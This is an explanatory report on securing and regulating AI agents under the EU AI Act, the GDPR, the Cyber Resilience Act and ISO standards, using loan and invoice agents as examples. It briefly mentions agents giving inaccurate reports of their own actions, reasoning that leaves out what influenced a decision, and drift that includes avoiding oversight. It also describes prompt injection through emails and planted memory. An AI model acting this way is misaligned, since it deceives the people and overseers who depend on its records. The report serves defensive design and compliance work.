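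Even a low failure rate may not be enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 10%. An error rate that would be acceptable for honest applications may be far too high for attacks that take almost no effort to repeat.

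Developers can train models to give trusted instructions more weight, and separate software can filter what an agent reads. These defences make an attack less likely to succeed, but the damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do.

### How tools widen the damage

Suppose the head of accounts uses an agent to summarise supplier emails each morning. Each further permission increases what a misdirected agent could do:

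| Permission | Possible result of an attack |
|---|---|
| Read the supplier mailbox | A false or incomplete summary |
| Send email | Confidential contracts reach an outsider |
| Delete email | The company loses its evidence in a dispute |
| Edit supplier records | Future payments go to a fraudster's account |
| Make payments | Money leaves the company immediately |

Combining tools also creates security risks. If an agent can read three confidential sources and has one way to send information out, there are three routes for a leak. Adding a second outgoing channel makes six. A web browser counts as an outgoing channel because a page request can carry information to whoever runs the site.

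AEPD warns that an agent with broad access can become a bridge between systems. An attacker who cannot log in to the customer database may reach it by emailing an agent that reads incoming mail and has access to the database. Jenkins and colleagues observe that granting agents more permissions to make them more autonomous exposes users to greater security and privacy risks.

### Least privilege in an email agent

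Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. The summarising agent needs to read one mailbox, but not to send or delete anything. The company can enforce this through the mail service's interface, which handles requests from other software:

1. An administrator registers the agent with the mail service and allows it to read the supplier mailbox.
2. The mail service issues a credential with that permission only.
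3. The agent's software presents the credential with each request.
4. The mail service checks the credential and returns the messages. If the agent asks to send or delete one, the service refuses.

The refusal does not depend on the prompt. A malicious email might lead the model to attempt a deletion, but it cannot add a permission to the credential. Nannini and colleagues call this privilege minimisation outside the generative model.

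When a mail service offers only broad permissions, the company can place a small program between the agent and the service. The program holds the full credential, passes on requests to read mail and blocks everything else. The agent never has access to the credential.

If the head of accounts later wants the agent to answer routine questions, the company could let it save drafts for a clerk, or have the intermediate program accept only addresses from the supplier register, rather than give the agent general permission to send. AEPD likewise recommends lists of approved services and checks on the values an agent enters into a tool. For the invoice agent, such a check could reject any payment to an account not in the register, whatever reason the agent gives.

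The same principle applies to data. In one of AEPD's examples, an agent that checks the grammar of an email does not need the recipient's name. It needs the name to send the email, but does not need to analyse the content.

Least privilege limits what an agent can do, but it does not make the agent's output reliable. After reading a misleading message, the read-only agent could still leave a supplier's complaint out of its summary. Because the agent cannot delete the complaint, a clerk can still find it in the mailbox.

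### Identities, credentials and approvals

If a company lets an agent use an employee's login, which many would find easiest, the agent has all of that employee's permissions, and the company cannot easily tell whether the agent or the employee took an action. The AEPD points out that letting an agent view a user's screen and control the cursor has a similar effect, because the agent can do whatever the user can.

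An agent should therefore have its own identity. The company can limit that identity's access to what the agent's task requires, and can disable it without locking out the employee. A company with many agents soon has many technical accounts to manage. Each account needs an owner and an end date, or it may keep its access long after people stop using the agent.

Credentials should also expire quickly, for example after 15 minutes rather than 90 days, to limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. But an attacker who still controls the agent can use it to obtain new credentials, so the company also has to be able to stop issuing them, for example when software outside the model detects that the agent is opening far more files than usual.

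An agent that delegates work to another should not pass on all its permissions. AEPD advises against delegating privileges between agents except in predefined flows. If the loan agent asks a specialist's agent to confirm a salary, the specialist's agent needs a credential for that one check, not access to the applicant's file.

For serious actions, the company can withhold permission until a person approves the specific action. For example, if a manager approves a €7,200 payment to a supplier, the agent would receive a single-use credential for that amount and account. If the agent then changes the account number, the payment system refuses the transfer.

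### The Spanish guidance on personal data

AEPD's guidance concerns the GDPR, so it is relevant to any agent that processes personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. This includes the invoice agent, because supplier emails contain names and contact details. The guidance is introductory and not binding, but the GDPR duties it explains are already in force.

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Using an agent does not change this, so the bank remains responsible for the data in its loan applications even if another company runs the agent on its behalf, usually as a processor. AEPD also rejects shifting all responsibility to the agent's user or to the person who supervises it, because the controller chose the agent and designed the process.

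The controller has to document where the data goes and what role each outside service has. It should also prevent the agent from giving consent without some form of control. Otherwise, an agent that accepts a website's terms to read an article could create a legal relationship that nobody at the company intended.

AEPD treats memory as a separate risk. A company that uses one agent for several purposes should consider separating its memory by purpose, case and user. If the loan agent stores all its notes together, one applicant's illness could influence another's assessment, and a planted instruction could affect both assessments. Separate memories confine such effects to one applicant's case.

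The company must also be able to find, correct and erase personal data in the agent's memory, including in summaries the agent wrote, when someone exercises their GDPR rights. Telling the agent to ignore a stored note does not erase it. The AEPD recommends fixed retention periods and the option to switch off lasting memory for some tasks.

The guidance also explains the "rule of 2", the heuristic against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action without human oversight. It began as a rule for browser security, and several authors adapted it for agents. AEPD applies it to an agent that answers email automatically. If the agent accepts messages from anyone, can open sensitive files and can reply by itself, the company should not allow it to run in that form. It can keep any two of these properties if it restricts the remaining one:

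| What the agent keeps | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | Prevent any action without human supervision |
| Sensitive data and autonomous action | Admit only information with guaranteed integrity and security |
| Untrusted input and autonomous action | Block access to sensitive or personal data |

The loan agent has to read documents from strangers and needs their financial details, so the bank has to supervise its actions. Under a strict reading, that would include even a harmless request for a missing payslip. The bank could avoid the extra approvals by giving that task to a separate program that receives only the applicant's reference number and the document type, and sends a fixed message. A malicious attachment could then at most trigger an unnecessary request.

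AEPD presents the rule as a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity. A company can follow it and still collect too much data or act on outdated records. The rule also depends on supervision being effective, which Anthropic's approval experiment gives reason to doubt. Removing a permission altogether, where possible, is safer than asking a tired reviewer to notice an attack.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act helps

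*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), sets cybersecurity requirements for connected devices and software products. Its duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. Most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems.

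A high-risk agent that complies with the CRA can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the CRA (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*), the product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, the manufacturer's processes must meet those in Part II, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union added a matching rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make the connection easier to find.

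This route does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider of the loan agent still has to prove those separately. An ordinary software security check is also not enough, because the European Commission's *Recital 77* states that the CRA risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including by exploiting weaknesses specific to AI.

Agents outside the CRA's scope cannot use this route either. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance, the CRA covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It does not cover software that runs remotely and that users only access, unless it supports a product the CRA covers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) interprets the guidance the same way. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*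 adds that software a company develops only for internal use is outside the scope.

| Agent | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent that customers install on their computers | Yes |
| Agent sold as a browser extension | Yes |
| Phone app that needs the manufacturer's own servers to work | Yes, including the server software |
| Loan agent that the bank uses only through a browser | Probably not |
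| Agent that a bank's IT staff build only for the bank | No |

Many business agents are web services, so their providers may be unable to use the CRA route. If such an agent is high-risk, its provider must still demonstrate compliance with Article 15(5) directly. Even for an installed agent, the CRA may not cover the whole system. A remote service counts as part of the product only if the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development, which probably excludes another company's language model.

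For agents that are not high-risk, the CRA can matter more than the AI Act. The provider of an installed coding agent has no duty under Article 15 of the AI Act, but will have to meet the CRA's security requirements. If the same company offers the agent only through a browser, it may have neither duty because the CRA focuses on products, even though the agent could do just as much damage.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to other standards

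ISO/IEC 42001 can help a company decide who approves an agent's access, but its Annex A has no specific control for access rights or credentials. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for identities, authentication, access rights and privileged accounts. A company that already applies these to its employees can extend them to agents, but may need to tighten them. For example, a yearly review of permissions may be too infrequent for an agent that gains new tools every few months, even if it suits employees whose jobs rarely change.

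ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It is a better source than ISO/IEC 42001 for technical detail on attacks, but it does not set requirements for certification. A company can use it to write its own controls, such as giving every agent a separate identity and having every credential expire within a day.

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both let a company decide how much risk to accept. The CRA is stricter. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the security it requires depends on the product's risks, intended purpose and foreseeable use, which may not match the manufacturer's appetite for risk. A company could therefore hold both certificates and still sell an installed agent that is not secure enough to be lawful.

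## What must be recorded and disclosed about an agent's actions?

The provider of a high-risk agent must document how it built the agent and design it to log what it does. The business that uses the agent must tell people about it and sometimes explain its decisions. For Annex III uses such as the loan agent, most of these duties begin on 2 December 2027. Separately, since 2 August 2026, the provider of any agent that deals directly with people, whatever its risk level, has normally had to make sure they know it is an AI.

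### Technical documentation

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Authorities and notified bodies use it to check whether the agent complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the agent's intended purpose, version and connections to outside software
- its architecture, main design choices and third-party components, such as the language model
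- the test methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity
- the risk management system, the changes planned in advance and the plan for monitoring after release

The software company should include an inventory of the loan agent's possible actions in its Annex IV documentation. Annex IV does not mention an agent's tools or permissions by name, but nobody could understand this agent's architecture without knowing that it can send email and write to the lending system.

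### What the log has to show

An agent's log records what it did, while its documentation describes what it can do. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and allow the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

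Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. The provider of any other agent must use the three purposes to work out which events to record. For the loan agent, a log of final recommendations would not be enough, because it would not show that the agent had opened the wrong applicant's file before making its recommendation.

The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* includes an exception where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6). Six months may be too short for a loan agent, since a rejected applicant may complain after eight. A bank should base the period on how long people can realistically challenge a decision.

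### A log entry for one tool call

Suppose the loan agent looks up an applicant's credit history. A useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Request | Assess application 20417, started by loan officer 88 |
| Versions | Model release 5.1, instructions version 14, access policy version 6 |
| Tool and parameters | Credit-history lookup, applicant reference 20417, last 36 months |
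| Data reached | One credit file: open loans and missed payments |
| Approval | Not required under access policy version 6 |
| Result | Successful, two missed payments found, response stored under reference C-9913 |

The software that carries out the tool call should write this entry, because an agent's own report may be wrong, as Shapira and colleagues found. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

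The version numbers let the bank tell whether the agent acted differently because of a new model, new instructions or a different applicant, and help it detect behavioural drift. If the agent delegates a task to another agent, that agent's log entries should carry the same application number. The log should also include blocked calls, since repeated attempts to open a forbidden file may be the first sign of an attack.

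### Why the agent's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but a stored copy of this text may not fully explain the action because it may leave out what influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, reports a test of this in which hints were added to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time.

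These rates do not apply directly to current agents, because both models date from early 2025 and were answering test questions rather than working with tools. But the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit the decisive factor. For example, if a hospital letter lowered an applicant's score, the loan agent might cite only her income in its reasoning.

The bank can test this by running the application several times with the letter and several times without it. If the recommendations consistently differ between the two sets, the letter probably affected them, whatever the written reasoning contains. A good log makes this test possible by identifying the documents and versions to use. The written reasoning is still worth keeping as a clue to where a mistake began.

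Some products show users an agent's reasoning, the less reliable part of the record, without detailed traces of its tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed public information on 30 prominent agents. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. Before buying an agent, a bank should check that it can obtain the tool records.

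### Logging under the ISO standards

Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers event logs. The organisation decides at which stages of an AI system's life to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance in Annex B suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and outputs outside the intended range. Unlike Article 12, this control can apply to the invoice agent, but an organisation can exclude the control if it gives a justification. The control does not set a minimum retention period.

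The guidance also fits a system with one output better than it fits an agent. A company could record each use of the invoice agent and every payment it made without recording which mailboxes it searched. To cover these steps, the company's own logging policy can require an entry for every tool call.

ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard for AI system logging, is more specific. It covers logging capabilities and requirements, and a common information model for describing events. When several companies run parts of one agent, such a model would help the bank combine their logs without first working out what each field means. Nannini and colleagues list the European draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, as a supporting standard for the Act, while prEN 18229-1 addresses the logging requirement itself. Until these texts are final, a provider can use them to design its log but gains no presumption of conformity.

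### Complete logs and data minimisation

A complete log helps investigators, but the GDPR allows a company to process only the personal data it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Agents make this conflict worse because the model often receives earlier material again at each step. If the log stores the model's full input every time, one hospital letter may appear dozens of times.

Much of the conflict disappears on a careful reading of Article 12, which requires a record of relevant events and not a copy of every document. The bank cannot use the GDPR as a reason to keep no logs, but it also cannot use the AI Act to justify keeping everything. Several measures can reduce the personal data in the log:

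- The log can refer to a document instead of copying it, for example "payslip, version 2". If someone later deletes the payslip, investigators lose the evidence, so the bank has to coordinate the two retention periods.
- The log can use application numbers instead of names. The entries are still personal data, because the bank can link them to applicants, but a stolen log reveals less.
- The bank can delete sensitive content earlier than the basic record of times, tools and approvals, as long as it meets the six-month minimum.
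- Only people who investigate problems need access to the full log. It also contains data about employees, such as how quickly each officer approves requests.

These measures make some investigations harder. A bank that removes all information about applicants' backgrounds from its logs may be unable to tell whether the agent treats one group worse than others. The bank should decide what it needs to be able to investigate with the log before choosing what to leave out.

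The Act sets no minimum retention period for the invoice agent's records. The accounts department can choose a period that covers the usual time for payment disputes, within the limits of the GDPR.

### What the bank and the applicant must be told

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that enable the deployer to understand and use a high-risk system properly. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The article does not expressly require a list of the agent's tools, but the software company should provide one, because the bank cannot supervise the agent properly without knowing what it can do.

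The deployer then has to tell the people affected that it uses the system. Article 26(7) covers workers and their representatives, and Article 26(11) covers people such as the loan applicants. The Commission says a company may combine the notice to applicants with the one Article 50 requires, although the two contain different information.

A notice that an agent is involved does not explain a rejection. Article 86 gives some people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies if:

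- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the GDPR often does for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

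The bank should base its explanation on the records and on what the loan officer did. It might tell the applicant that the agent calculated repayments at 45% of her income, that the bank's limit is 40%, and that an officer checked both figures before rejecting the application. A justification that the agent writes afterwards could include a reason that played no part in the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for requests, which is another reason to keep the logs longer than six months.

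### When must an agent identify itself as an AI?

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain this requirement in the most detail. According to their cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

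The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) covers agents that can interact with the people who instruct them or with others, for example by making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also includes agents in its explanation of the article. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, the Commission expects the provider to build in disclosure for every situation where such interaction is reasonably likely.

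The Commission also expects the agent to disclose who it is acting for. This is sensible, since a supplier who agrees to a discount needs to know who the customer is. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a court might not accept the extra requirement.

The form of the notice depends on the channel. An email can carry a label at the top, while a phone call needs a spoken statement at the start, because a tone alone is not enough. Putting a clause in the terms and conditions or calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough either. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, such as financial advice and complaints handling. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks.

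| Situation | Is a notice required? |
|---|---|
| The invoice agent emails a supplier by itself | Yes |
| A clerk properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as the supplier's contact | No |
| An agent telephones a restaurant to book a table | Yes |
| Two agents negotiate and no person sees their messages | No |
| An employee takes over from one of the two agents | Yes, when the employee first deals with the remaining agent |
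| Trained staff knowingly use an internal AI assistant | Probably not, because it is obvious |

The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations with almost no doubt, and does not accept general public awareness of AI agents as a reason to omit the notice. The exception for human review does not apply merely because a clerk could intervene, or when a clerk sends 200 drafts without reading them.

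Under Article 50(1), the provider is responsible for the notice even when another business uses the agent. A contract can assign practical tasks to that business, but it does not remove the provider's duty. Staufer and colleagues found, however, that companies selling agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers. A customer that builds its own agent on one of these companies' platforms may itself be the provider.

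### Recipients who never chose to deal with an agent

Suppose a tenant asks a personal agent to call a plumber and negotiate a lower price. The plumber has never seen the agent's terms of service and did not choose to deal with an AI. The Act's deployer duties do not apply to the tenant because she is using the agent privately, but the provider's disclosure duty still applies. The agent must therefore identify itself as an AI at the start of the call.

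If the plumber hands the phone to a colleague, that person needs a notice too, because the duty applies to each person's first interaction. The same problem arises when someone forwards an email and a colleague replies. A label on every email is a simple solution, though people may stop noticing it.

The tenant might also tell the agent to pretend to be her. An instruction in the agent's prompt might not stop it from complying, so the provider should have separate software play the notice before the conversation starts. For email, the program that sends the message can add the notice. If the tenant copies the agent's text and sends it herself, the recipient is dealing with her, so Article 50(1) requires no notice.

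A business could still remove the label with its own mail filter. This might not breach Article 50(1), which places no duty on deployers, but misleading a consumer this way could breach other laws. Providers can make removal harder but cannot control every system a message passes through.

Article 50 protects people from being deceived by agents, but it doesn't give them a right to avoid dealing with one. Even after the plumber is told that he is talking to an agent, the article gives him no right to speak to a person or to insist that the tenant call him herself. He can hang up, but he may lose the job.

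Agents that use websites are harder to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents explicitly used browser identification and network settings that resemble those of human visitors. Only seven published stable technical identifiers that websites could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Article 50(1) does not require an agent to identify itself to a website's software if no person is involved. But if the agent fills in a contact form and an employee answers, the employee should know that an agent wrote the message.

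### Marking what an agent produces

Article 50(2) also requires the provider to mark synthetic content and make the marks detectable. An email from the invoice agent may therefore need both a visible notice for the supplier and a mark that software can find.

The Commission applies the marking duty to content that people will perceive. It excludes source code, an agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests, and messages that only other machines process. Correcting grammar or translating a text does not trigger the duty, but summarising a text does. A narrow exception covers strictly technical business output that a limited group uses inside the organisation, with safeguards against sharing it outside, so an email to a supplier would not qualify.

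Text is difficult to mark reliably. Information in an email's header disappears when someone copies the message into another document, and a short message leaves little room for a hidden pattern in the wording. The Commission requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, taking into account its cost and the state of the art.

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, to demonstrate compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. Providers that do not sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission advises them to compare their measures with the code. The code does not cover Article 50(1),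 so signing it does not show that an agent identifies itself properly on the phone.

Article 50 also requires deployers to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and to label deep fakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest. Private correspondence does not count as published text. But if a company's agent calls customers in a clone of the director's voice, the company may have to disclose the deep fake, in addition to the provider's notice that the caller is an AI.

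### What developers publish about safety

In their survey, Staufer and colleagues also examined what developers disclose about the safety of their agents, using information available up to the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%).

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
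| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Support for watermarking generated media | 3 |

The AI Agent Index website also reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, criticises developers for concentrating on the underlying model. The criticism is fair because a model's test results do not show what happens after a company connects the model to a mailbox and a payment system.

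The survey measures disclosure and does not show how safe the agents are. The researchers did not test them, and a developer may have carried out evaluations without publishing the results. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four out of 30 provided substantive comments. The data were collected before Article 50 applied, so the figure of 21 agents does not show how many providers break the rule today.

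The Act will not fill most of these gaps in public information. Article 11 documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, and Article 13 instructions go to deployers. A provider can comply with both articles without publishing its safety tests, and neither article applies to an agent that is not high-risk.

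## When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

A high-risk agent needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the agent's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule works well when a company releases a new version, but it is much harder to apply when an agent's behaviour shifts gradually during use.

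### The conditions in Article 3(23)

The July 2026 amendment did not change the definition of a substantial modification. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has four conditions:

- The AI system changes.
- The change comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
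- The change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The last condition, that the change "affects" compliance, is the vaguest. It could cover any change that alters the agent's accuracy, or only one that puts compliance in doubt. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product law, supports the narrower reading. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that, under the guide, a modified product counts as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

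Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider does not distribute the agent again and the same bank keeps using it. Under the Blue Guide, the provider can reuse tests and documents for anything the change has not affected.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. Such a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

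Suppose the software company plans to retrain the loan agent every three months on recent applications. It documents the kind of data it will use, the tests it will run before each release and a maximum rate of wrong recommendations of 1% for every group of applicants. Retraining within that plan does not require a new assessment. If retraining raises the error rate for applicants with foreign payslips to 3%, the change is outside the plan.

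Providers therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A broad first assessment costs more but can cover more later changes. But a provider could hardly plan for "any future tool", because nobody can test a tool that does not exist yet.

### Five changes to the loan agent

| Change | Is a new assessment necessary? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses among its listed tools | No, if the provider assessed and tested this | Clear |
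| The company connects a new tool | Yes, if the tool was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Clear at the extremes |
| The agent accumulates memory | Possibly, if the memory changes its behaviour | Disputed |
| The company retrains the agent on user data | Not within planned limits, otherwise possibly | Mostly clear |
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | Depends on the plan and the effect | Disputed |

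**Listed tools.** Nannini and colleagues consider the use of listed tools part of an agent's normal operation if the provider has documented and tested it. They treat learning within a single session and looking up documents the same way. But an agent can combine listed tools in a way nobody foresaw. If the loan agent starts using its calendar and email to arrange home visits, the original assessment probably does not cover that.

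Giving an agent a currency converter for foreign payslips may change very little. Connecting a tool that searches applicants' social media is probably a substantial modification, because it brings in new personal data and new risks of bias. According to Schnurr, revising system prompts, replacing safety filters and changing human oversight can also alter a system's risk. Changing a setting, such as lowering the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, can matter even if the code stays the same.

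Some treat an agent's stored notes as input, so saving them does not change the system. Others treat memory as part of the system, because the agent would decide differently without it. It is also unclear whether an agent that saves notes without updating its model "continues to learn" under Article 43(4). A provider can avoid much of this dispute by including memory in the first assessment, with limits on what the agent may store and for how long, because Article 3(23) excludes changes foreseen in that assessment from its definition of substantial modification, whether or not the system continues to learn.

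**Retraining.** Nannini and colleagues think updates to a model's weights may count as a substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested them. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool that a company regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but the tool's performance across demographic groups may still shift, so the provider needs to check each group after every retraining.

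**A new model.** Article 3(23) does not specify who must make the change, so the software company cannot ignore a new model just because it was the developer who switched models. People disagree about how much the company must plan for such a change in its first assessment to avoid a new one. The company could commit in the first assessment to repeat all its tests and accept a new model only if the results stay within set limits. This is reasonable for a minor update, but less convincing for a new generation of models with abilities nobody had assessed. In either case, the company should fix the model version in its contract so that the agent does not switch to a new model before the tests.

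An agent can also behave differently because another system has changed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's warning system sets its alarm thresholds using a risk score from a second system. When the second system's provider recalibrates the score as planned, the warning system may perform worse even though nobody has modified it. A loan agent that relies on outside credit scores has the same weakness.

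Testing a new version on real applicants may itself raise the question of whether a new assessment is needed. Schnurr notes that if the software company sends 5% of applications to an updated agent, this could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though Article 60 allows such testing under certain conditions. The company can reduce this risk by testing on stored applications first.

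An agent that is not high-risk has no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with, but it may still start being used for a high-risk task. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to prepare for job interviews, and the agent ranks the candidates, which is a high-risk use. Nobody deliberately changed the agent's purpose, and Schnurr considers Article 25, the rule on changes of purpose, poorly suited to this situation.

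### The guidelines on substantial modification

In November 2025, the European Commission said it planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification. It had not done so by early December 2026. Its May 2026 draft on high-risk systems covers only classification, and Schnurr called the modification guidelines "forthcoming" that June.

Schnurr proposes that they include lists of changes that do and do not count as a substantial modification, as existing guidance on medical device software does. He also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to one. Such a check would be particularly useful for agents, which may gain a minor tool every month and be quite different after a year. But Schnurr warns that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their systems.

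### Why drift fits the rules poorly

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a deployed agent acts, without a new release. According to Nannini and colleagues, its causes include new ways of using tools, memory that builds up across sessions, text an attacker has planted in that memory, and strategies for avoiding oversight.

The Blue Guide's test for software was designed for separate updates. Before releasing an update, a company can check whether it is a substantial modification and delay it if necessary. Drift changes the agent without a release, so the company can discover the change only afterwards, when the agent may already have handled hundreds of applications outside its assessed limits.

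Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They find it unclear whether a drifting product has been "made available" again, which is one of the Blue Guide's conditions. The AI Act largely removes that difficulty, because Article 43(4) applies even if the current deployer continues to use the system. But the Act does not help a provider work out when gradual drift became a substantial modification.

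### Making drift measurable

To solve this, Nannini and colleagues propose treating an agent's changing state as part of its versioned design. Their minimum has four parts, which the software company could apply to the loan agent as follows:

1. **Versioned records.** At set intervals, the company saves the agent's tool list, memory and policies, including its permissions. It can then run an earlier version again.
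2. **A behavioural baseline.** During the conformity assessment, the company records how the agent normally behaves, for example how often it refers applications to a specialist and how many errors it makes for each group.
3. **Thresholds.** Software compares current behaviour with the baseline and raises an alert if a measure leaves its permitted range.
4. **A decision procedure.** A named person investigates the alert, decides whether the change meets Article 3(23) and records the reasons.

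The Act does not require this method, but using it gives a provider evidence that it would otherwise lack. The saved memory may contain personal data, so the company must be able to erase an applicant's details from old copies too. Erasing them may change how an old version of the agent behaves.

### When escalations fall from 12% to 5%

Suppose the loan agent escalated 12% of applications to a specialist during a large baseline test. In a later period, it escalates only 5%.

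The company first has to consider whether the drop in escalations could be due to chance. If the agent escalated two of 40 applications in the later period, the drop may be due to chance, because an agent with an unchanged 12% rate would escalate two or fewer about 13% of the time. If it escalated 20 of 400, chance is a very poor explanation, because the probability of 20 or fewer at that rate is below one in 100,000. These calculations assume that the applications are independent.

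The bank may also be receiving different applications. In the baseline, half the applications were ordinary and half were complicated, for example because the applicant was self-employed. The table shows two ways in which the overall rate could fall to 5%:

| Applications | Baseline, per 400 | Different cases | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 of 200 (4%) | 15 of 375 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
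| Complicated | 40 of 200 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| All | 48 of 400 (12%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

In the "different cases" column, the agent treats each type of application as before, but the bank receives far fewer complicated ones. In the last column, the mix of applications is the same and the agent escalates both types less often, which suggests drift.

The two groups may differ in other ways, so the company should also run the same stored applications through the old and new versions several times. It has to use stored replies from the credit-history service, because new data could distort the comparison. If the old version still escalates 12% and the new one 5%, the agent has changed. The company can then restore the old parts one at a time. If the rate returns to 12% with the old memory, the memory is the likely cause.

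Even real drift is not automatically a substantial modification. The agent may escalate fewer applications because it has become better at handling complicated cases. The company has to check whether the agent makes more errors on the applications it no longer escalates, and whether the first assessment relied on escalation as human oversight. If the change affects compliance, the company can restore the assessed version or assess the changed one.

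The company should set the threshold carefully, because with 400 applications a month, a permitted range of 9% to 15% would produce a false alarm roughly every year and a half. It should also compare each month with the original baseline, not just the previous month. A fall from 12% to 5% over a year is only about 0.6 percentage points a month, which is easy to mistake for chance.

### Can a company sell an agent with untraceable drift?

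Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently" meet the Act's requirements. They argue that if a provider cannot tell whether its agent is still within the assessed limits, it cannot satisfy the rules on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. In a later summary, one of them calls this "the legal position now".

That conclusion was premature even in April 2026, because the high-risk duties were not due to begin until August. They have since been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. Until the duties begin, they do not prevent a company from selling such an agent, so the conclusion is best read as a warning to companies designing agents for later sale.

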